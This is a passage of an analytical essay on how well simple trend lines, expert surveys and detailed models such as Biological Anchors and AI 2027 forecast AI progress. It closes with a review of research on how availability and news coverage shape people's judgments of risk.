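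The institute's summary scores the rules on all 38 questions together, so their success doesn't show that they beat anyone on the AI questions. The no-change rule must have failed on the olympiad, since no AI system had reached the gold-medal standard before, and trend extrapolation had no earlier medals to work from. On MATH, a trend forecast would have depended on when it was made, because the best score jumped from about 7% to 50% in July 2022, while the tournament was running. The tournament is good evidence for using simple rules on a mixed set of questions about the next three years, but much weaker evidence for using them on AI.

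### Short-run accuracy and views on catastrophe

The tournament's participants also estimated long-run risks, including the chance of human extinction by 2100. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between that accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

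This means that neither side of the argument about AI catastrophe can claim that the tournament's better forecasters agree with it. Forecasting skill may still matter, because luck strongly affects scores over 38 questions and can hide a correlation. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, which a study of 169 people could easily miss. More results will arrive in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

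### A year of AI forecasts

A later survey focused on AI. AI Digest, a newsletter publisher, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results. Five questions concerned benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing AI systems. The table adds a no-change forecast, which counts the scores of OpenAI's o3 model where the survey included them.

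| Benchmark | No change | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was closer than the no-change forecast on all five. On OSWorld, the no-change rule would have missed by 48 points, and the forecasters missed by about 13. We would expect this from the previous section's comparison with flu, since these scores mostly rise. The survey shows that informed people can beat the no-change rule on AI, but it can't show whether they beat trend extrapolation, because many respondents said they were extending past trends.

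The forecasters' largest miss was on Cybench. Instead of extending the trend in past scores, some of those who explained their forecasts argued that the test was hard, or that companies would hesitate to report high scores because these might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. On SWE-Bench Verified, by contrast, people gave reasons to expect especially fast progress, such as the companies' habit of tuning their models for that test, and the median forecast was too high. These arguments were all sensible, but they made the forecasts less accurate.

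Revenue was harder to forecast than test scores. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The error came partly from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also made the reasonable assumption that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew to 4.8 times its level at the end of 2024. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

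The no-change rule was more accurate than the median forecast on public opinion. About 0.45% of Americans had named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was that this share would rise to 2%, but it rose to only 0.625%. The respondents correctly expected fast progress in AI but wrongly expected the public to react to it as quickly.

These forecasters were atypical. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their forecasts might look accurate in any year of fast progress. But respondents who expected such machines after 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected them sooner.

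### How to fit a trend line

Much of the argument about the pace of AI concerns one trend line. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. The fitting takes three steps:

1. Measure or estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, and record which tasks each AI system completes.
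2. For each system, fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.
3. Plot the systems' horizons against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same distance, and draw the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps as small as possible.

The usual curve in the second step is

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where t is the time a person needs and k sets how quickly success falls. When t equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. With k = 1, it is a quarter of H.

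The line in the third step is

log₂ H = a + b × (years since the start)

If b is 3, the horizon doubles three times a year, or once every four months. A forecaster extrapolates by reading the line at a later date. Small differences in slope soon become large differences in hours. A horizon that doubles every seven months is 3.3 times as long after one year and 11 times as long after two. One that doubles every four months is 8 times as long after one year and 64 times as long after two.

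### Where to start the line

In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of that year. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that the best system then measured was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She suspected that progress had sped up, so her median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile about 40.

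How much the horizon should have grown depends on which systems the line includes. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had given doubling times for different periods. Applying each of them to a horizon of five hours gives these forecasts for one year later:

| Period | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | about 210 days | 17 hours |
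| 2024 | about 185 days | 20 hours |
| 2025, up to August | about 135 days | 33 hours |

METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026, a year after the release of Opus 4.5. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the line from 2025 came closest, and the long-run line was too low by more than a factor of two.

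The most recent data are not always the best choice, because choosing a starting date involves the same trade-off between bias and variance that separates simple rules from flexible ones. A trend line fitted to many years of systems has low variance, but it is biased if the pace has changed. Fitting only a few recent systems lets the line adapt quickly, but one unusual release can tilt it badly. The pace had changed in 2026, but in another year the recent line might have been the wrong one.

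Cotra's revision shows the risk of relying on the latest data point. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded that her forecast of 24 hours by December was much too low. Her new guess was over 100 hours. Getting from 12 hours to 100 by the end of the year requires a doubling about every three and a half months, which was not far-fetched. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the same growth would lead to 44 hours from the low end or 550 from the high end. The November figure of about 40 hours matches the 80th percentile of her first forecast and is well below the revised one. METR had changed its tasks by then, and a stronger system may still appear before the year ends, but so far the revision seems to have overshot.

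Cotra also forecast whether AI systems would complete ten particular tasks by the end of 2026, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. In August she reported on Planned Obsolescence that AI systems had completed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the year's mathematical olympiad. They had probably also completed a third, making a simple visual novel. From the harder group, they had arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, but they were far from being able to organise a wedding. Cotra thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. However, her original probabilities imply that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be completed by December, which fits the August count fairly well.

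### An expert panel and a seven-month doubling

Experts made a similar forecast a few months after Cotra. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which participants forecast the longest 80% horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the progress that experts had expected over eight months came within three weeks of the survey's opening.

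Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December is one doubling about every seven months, almost exactly the long-run pace. A doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. So the experts as a group did no better than an old trend line would have, and probably worse than a newer one. Progress also comes in jumps as new systems are released, and a record that is about to be broken will often lie below the trend line, so a forecaster who starts from the current record instead of the line will tend to forecast too low.

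The panel's longer-range forecast was even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a system would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Even at one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to eight in about 17 months, by the autumn of 2027. Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but they did not forecast one for 2026.

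### Straight lines and accelerating curves

A straight line on METR's chart means exponential growth, so if progress is accelerating, the line bends upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible trends on four measures of AI capability. They included a single straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date.

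Epoch AI compared the curves using a method that guards against overfitting. It fitted each curve to the early data only, used it to predict later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main test was the average size of the errors over the following six months.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizon, a general index of capabilities and an index of mathematics scores. Two separate straight lines described the data on these three best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a machine-learning test in which systems get only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but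 it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

A simple rule won this contest, but the researchers who chose where to put its break knew by 2026 that reasoning models had mattered. Nobody could have fitted a separate line to those models in the summer of 2024, because the public had not yet seen one. Testing a curve on later data prevents it from using those results in advance, but researchers can still choose which curves to test after seeing the whole history. Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines on individual measures, so it could not settle on a precise growth rate. Forecasts for the next three years can differ enormously even when the curves agree about the next six months.

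### When the test runs out or changes

Most tests have a maximum score, but a trend line can rise past it. A few respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest theoretically possible. Scores on benchmarks that report a percentage often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest or faulty questions remain. A line fitted to the steep middle part will overshoot near the top.

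A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but it becomes very uncertain when the tasks are too easy for the system. Cotra noted in February that METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. If a system can do nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours.

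The remedy is to add longer tasks, but that changes the measure. METR (2026) expanded its collection in January and found that the trend was sensitive to the mix of tasks. People had timed only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and the other times were estimates. The November update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so part of the difference between January and November horizons may come from the change in tasks.

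In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles, and the line moves up without changing its slope. The slope would change only if the errors differed between short and long tasks, which could happen if the people who timed the harder tasks were more skilled. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

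*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid progress through the easier range can make the trend line look steeper than the underlying improvement. Outside that range, multiplying task length by the same factor added about the same difficulty, which is reassuring for forecasts about longer tasks.

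### Tasks without a checkable answer

METR's line was still rising after its November update, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. That is nearly twice the long-run pace in Greenblatt's figures, but only about 1.2 times the pace of 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they added in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

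The systems did much worse on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. METR asked AI systems to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. It also asked systems to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Companies can train a system intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but there is no quick way to check whether a research direction is promising. Epoch AI made the same point about the acceleration it found, which was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

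Extending the trend line therefore supports a forecast only about checkable tasks. Someone who uses it to predict when AI will run a company, or do all of an AI laboratory's research, also assumes that skill at checkable tasks will carry over to other work, and the trend line provides no evidence for or against that assumption.

### When AI speeds up its own development

An ordinary trend line assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at much the same rate. That assumption looks doubtful if AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR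 thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The choice of starting date matters here too. Mowshowitz describes the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as the twelve months before October 2025. If progress had already begun to speed up in 2025, the longer period would have a lower average pace, making the latest year look faster by comparison.

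The width of the interval matters even more for a forecast. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If that growth sped up by a factor of 1.3, the horizon would be about 15 times as long after a year; a factor of 2 would make it 64 times as long, and a factor of 3, 512 times. Cotra points out that if the acceleration also reinforces itself, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. But the trend could also flatten if new ideas become harder to find or computing power for experiments runs short. Judging which is more likely requires a view of what causes progress, which extrapolating past results does not provide.

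## Do detailed models of AI timelines improve on a simple trend?

A timeline model forecasts when AI will reach some level of ability by dividing progress into its causes, estimating each one and combining the estimates. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, a draft of over 200 pages from 2020. Cotra estimated when a developer would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic.

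### The steps of Biological Anchors

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative AI would need, so Cotra made several guesses based on the human brain. Epoch AI summarises them, with the weight she gave to each:

| Guess about the computation needed | Typical value in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| All that a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
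| Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than these guesses suggest | | 10% |

"Feedback" here means finding out whether a change to the network was an improvement. The longer that takes, the more data the training needs.

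Cotra then forecast how fast the available computation would grow. She expected spending on the largest training runs to double every two years after 2025, which is growth by a factor of about 1.4 a year. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, which gives another factor of 1.3. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, for a further factor of about 1.3. Multiplied together, these make effective computation grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year, though she put a ceiling on each of the three.

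The last step finds the date at which the available computation catches up with the computation needed:

Years to wait = log(needed / available) / log(yearly growth)

If transformative AI takes 10³⁵ FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's guesses, it needs a trillion times the compute used for GPT-3. With compute growing 2.4 times a year, reaching that amount would take about 31 years, until 2051. Her full calculation, with all the guesses and ceilings, gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

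### A correction in the wrong direction

That median now looks much too late. We can't score it until transformative AI arrives, but we can already check some of its inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares them with Epoch AI's measurements from 2020 to 2025. Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices, which is impressive for a forecast made before the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3.0. By this account, her forecast implied that effective computation would grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.4 above, probably because Cotra expected an unusually fast build-up until 2025.) Algorithms explain a factor of 2.3 in that threefold gap. Most of the rest seems to come from companies training their models for longer, which she left out.

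The measured figure is not an outlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates for language models, in which the required computation halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 to 4 each year.

Cotra's main source was closer to the truth than her own estimate. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had studied how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 2^(12/16), or about 1.7, each year. Cotra thought this was too fast for a transformative AI, because researchers could test improvements directly on a narrow, well-defined task like AlexNet's but not on an AI that did not exist yet. Such an AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She therefore roughly doubled the halving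 time in her estimate.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain in one year | Gain in ten years | Date from the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, after shading | 1.3 times | 14 times | 2051 |
| Her main source | 1.7 times | 180 times | 2044 |
| Later measurement | 3.0 times | 59,000 times | 2036 |

The last column keeps Cotra's own growth rates for spending and prices. The shading made the ten-year error 13 times larger, but the estimate would have been far too low even without it. In this rough version of the model, the shading accounts for seven of the fifteen years between the first date and the last.

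Cotra gave two sensible reasons for adjusting her estimate in one direction, but there was also a good reason to adjust it the other way. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found many of the available savings. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and building the most advanced AI is a hard task. Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that some readers would think it more reasonable to adjust the other way.

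Doubts like hers are usually a better reason to widen a range than to move its centre. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and hardware prices, which made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now favour.

### Can better inputs rescue the model?

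Astral Codex Ten defends the structure of Cotra's model. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation and better use of it. Yudkowsky had expected a change of method to make such calculations irrelevant, but so far none has. Reasoning models come closest to being an exception, because part of their ability comes from computation they use while answering, which Cotra did not model.

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median about ten years earlier, to the early 2040s. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's version gives AGI in 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's growth rates.

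The growth rates account for only part of that change. *Takeoff speeds update*, apparently the 2025 report card behind this claim, starts from a date of about 2040 for full automation of the economy. Raising the growth of effective computation from 2.5 to 12 times a year moves that date only to late 2034. Getting to about 2030 also requires cutting the computation needed from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. This cut is based on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and the update calls it the more debatable change. The 2030 date is also untested. It matches what many people now expect, but 2050 also matched what at least some of Cotra's readers expected when she chose it.

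Much of the criticism from 2020 onward concerned the guesses about brains and evolution. The evolutionary guess was open to criticism because Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm. In the rough version above, though, a tenfold error in the computation needed moves the date by less than three years. The requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of about 700,000 to move the date as much as the error about algorithms. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image recognition, but mentioned it almost as an aside.

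A much simpler version of the method may have done better. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each compared the growth of computing power with the number of operations a brain performs per second, and forecast human-level AI in the late 2020s. But Hans Moravec, using the same approach, had forecast 2010 and then revised it to 2040. Because the method produced forecasts spread over thirty years, one of them was likely to look good afterwards.

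### AI 2027 and the shape of a curve

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. An accompanying timeline model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

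One version of the model extended METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, starting from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to steady doubling and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

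The total stays below 45 months however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The physicist who writes as titotal showed that this happens whatever the starting horizon is (titotal, 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*).

One forecaster's threshold for a superhuman coder was a horizon of 250 hours, or about a month and a half of work. Reaching it from 15 minutes requires ten doublings, which take 29 months on the accelerating curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would require another 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady rate but add only 15 months on the curve. A Reddit user who put the 15-nanosecond start into the published code still got a most likely date in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. If a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter barely affects a curve's forecast, the forecast comes mostly from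 the curve's shape.

METR's data could not determine the shape of the trend. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points, and they matched the past almost equally well. But by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months, which is the problem of variance again. Some of the model's apparent detail also had no direct effect on its results. The write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

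Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and awarded titotal $500. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also argued that forecasters have to include important influences even without good data on them. This is a fair objection to relying on a straight line, because anyone who does so assumes that those influences will be small or will roughly cancel out.

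Even so, the group's next model shows how much its forecast depended on modelling choices. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* moved the median date for full automation of coding later by three to five years, more because of changes to the modelling than because of new evidence. For example, the old version had not properly allowed for research getting harder as the easier ideas run out. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

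The original model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland had shifted his own forecast to 2030 because he suspected the model had errors he couldn't identify. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. His adjustment seems to have helped, unlike Cotra's shading, but so far the evidence for that is his own later opinion.

### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

AI 2027 included predictions specific enough to check. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in early 2026 and estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

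| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| An AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% is an average over categories of predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, but nearly half of those concerned computing power. In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. This is a respectable record for such an aggressive scenario, even allowing for self-grading by its authors.

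The time horizon did better than most measures. It grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the publicised graph, which contained an error.

That result is weak evidence on whether the accelerating curve was right. After ten months, the curve is only about 12% above a straight line that keeps the curve's initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and METR's measurements are far too imprecise to show the difference. The line would therefore have earned nearly the same grade for 2025. By three years, however, the line has multiplied the horizon by 256 and the curve has multiplied it by about 40,000.

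### What a model can do that a line can't

No good evidence so far shows that detailed models give more accurate dates than simple trends. The AI Futures Project's work suggests that much of the detail may not matter for the date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a model with three inputs gave results similar to the full one. In Kokotajlo's version of the simple model, AI currently doubles the speed of programmers at AI companies, the speed-up minus one (now 1) doubles every five months, and automated coding corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which leads to spring 2028. The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for both, and Lifland had seen some of the simple model's results before settling on his inputs.

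A detailed model does let us find out why a forecast failed. If Cotra had only announced that transformative AI would arrive in 2050, nobody could have traced the error to algorithmic progress or worked out what a better estimate would imply. She could also have learned in advance, by spending a few minutes trying 1.7 and 3.0 in place of 1.3, that this input deserved far more research than the worms did. But she spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

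Outsiders can run such tests too if the modellers publish their code. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a reader of AI 2027 who found the accelerating curve suspicious and set its probability to almost zero before seeing titotal's full critique. When a forecast gives just a date, readers who distrust it can only accept or ignore it.

Models can also help answer policy questions that a trend line can't, such as what would happen if a government limited the computing power available to AI companies. A line through past results doesn't include computing power. The AI Futures Project now simulates the training of the leading AI system partly to estimate the effects of such limits. Those estimates depend on how much of AI's progress comes from computing power, so anyone using them to choose a policy should first check whether they would make the same choice under a different assumption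 about that share.

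## Does judging by what comes to mind distort the risk from AI?

People with an opinion about the danger from AI are more likely to think of a film, a news story or something that happened to a friend than of a timeline model, which most of them have never seen. Psychologists use the term "availability heuristic" for judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a demonstration that Yudkowsky retells, Tversky and Kahneman asked whether R is more often the first or the third letter of English words. Most people say the first, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park", but R is more often the third.

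Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, separately tested two ways of judging a risk by what comes to mind. The first is to count remembered cases. Someone who wonders whether heart attacks or breast cancer kill more people recalls the relatives, friends and acquaintances who died of each, and picks the cause with more cases. The second is to judge by how easily each cause of death comes to mind, without recalling any cases. The two methods can give different answers. Murder may come to mind more easily than strokes even for someone who has lost three acquaintances to strokes and none to murder.

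### Forty-one ways to die

In the classic study of availability and risk, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. The table shows some of the answers from a group of 39 people, who had been told that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000. The typical estimate is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few extreme guesses.

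| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

People knew roughly which causes of death were common and which were rare, but their estimates were too high for the rare ones and too low for the common ones. They also wrongly thought that floods killed more people than asthma, and that homicide killed almost as many as strokes, which killed 11 times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought that dramatic deaths were easier to remember and that newspapers reported more of them.

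Even so, the estimate for homicide was less than half the true number. When researchers say that people overestimate homicide, they mean in comparison with other causes that kill about as many people. Someone might likewise rank the risk from AI too high on a list of dangers and still underestimate its probability.

The tendency to guess too high for rare causes of death and too low for common ones may have little to do with memory. Any set of noisy guesses shows it, because a guess about a very rare cause has more room to be too high than too low. Hertwig and colleagues found the same tendency in their own data, but it reversed when they grouped causes by people's guesses instead of by true frequency. Causes that people guessed to be rare were more common than guessed, and causes that people guessed to be common were rarer. In a survey about AI, if the true chance of extinction were one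 in a million, careless answers alone would push the average far above it.

### What the newspapers printed

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed up the 1978 study by counting reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, in alternate months over a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises their finding that diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on diseases.

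The number of deaths that the two newspapers reported from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates. Some of this could be because common causes get both more reports and higher estimates. But when Combs and Slovic held the true frequency constant, the correlations rose to 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. Among causes that killed similar numbers of people, the ones with more coverage tended to get higher estimates.

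Yudkowsky cites these two figures in his chapter on global risks but leaves out Slovic and colleagues' caution that, while newspapers may shape what people believe, editors may also print what people already think is important. The correlations are also between averages for each cause of death, so they don't show that people who read more about murder gave higher estimates for it.

News coverage still doesn't match what people die from. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared US deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with articles about those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people that year.

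People's estimates follow the news much less closely than the 1978 study suggested. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed that study along with German and Swiss studies of almost the same causes of death. He ranked the causes by true frequency, by media coverage and by people's estimates. Relative to their true ranks, dramatic causes stood about ten places higher than undramatic ones in media coverage, but only about one place higher in people's estimates, a difference that could easily have been zero. Only the 1978 American data showed a clear bias towards dramatic causes.

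Pachur worked on both of the newer studies, so the eight data sets he also examined from other researchers are a useful check. People in those studies estimated the same kinds of deaths, and none of the eight data sets gave clear evidence of the bias. All 11 data sets together were inconclusive, and if there is an effect, it is small. The evidence for the famous finding about dramatic risks therefore comes largely from one sample of 70 people in Oregon.

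News coverage may affect people's worry differently from their estimates of frequency. Our World in Data cites a survey in which Americans who often followed local crime news were more than three times as likely to be extremely concerned about crime as those who rarely did. People in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reasons both to read about crime and to worry about it, so the survey doesn't show that the news caused the worry. *Comparing frequency of online news coverage worldwide mortality and perceived risk* also found that people saw diseases and injuries with more coverage as riskier. But in that study, coverage also rose with the number of deaths worldwide, so people who followed the news got a partly accurate picture of the risks.

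### Counting the people you know

People may base their estimates on their own lives rather than on the news. In all three studies that Pachur reanalysed, the number of deaths that people could recall among family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates, even after he allowed for the true frequencies. In the two newer studies, media coverage did not.

Hertwig and colleagues tested this more directly. They showed German students pairs of risks and asked which was more common. For 106 pairs of causes of death, the students were right 71% of the time. The students also estimated the number of deaths or cases for each risk. Their estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, which is about as accurate as people's guesses of countries' populations.

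The researchers then compared four explanations of the answers. Counting recalled cases did well, and ease did not, whether they measured it by mentions in the German press or by how quickly students recognised the name of a disease. Across 14 comparisons, counting came first in five and ease in three. But a different explanation also came first in five and tied with counting in the last one. On this account, people keep a rough running record of how often things happen, and their estimates drift towards the middle. The study therefore doesn't prove that people count cases, but it does show that counting them would work fairly well. Here are the rank correlations with the true frequencies, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

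| Set of risks | Cases recalled from people's own circles | Mentions in the German press |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of death | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Types of cancer | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Infectious diseases | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Ranking the causes of death by press mentions was almost as accurate as ranking them by recalled cases. The list ran from fireworks to heart disease, and even a distorted source is good enough to rank causes that differ so much in how many people they kill. Press mentions were noticeably less accurate for the cancers and infections.

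A simple formula shows when counting cases gives the right answer:

Recalled cases of A / recalled cases of B = (actual cases of A / actual cases of B) × (share of A's cases that reach memory / share of B's cases that reach memory)

The shortcut works when the last ratio is close to one, meaning that events reach memory roughly in proportion to how often they occur. The ratio is usually close to one within a family, where people remember an uncle's death whether he died in a plane crash or of a heart attack. In the news, it can be far from one. In the 1978 study, there were 1.3 suicides for every homicide, but the local newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often. A homicide was therefore about 12.5 times as likely as a suicide to reach its readers. In a related experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common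 than suicide.
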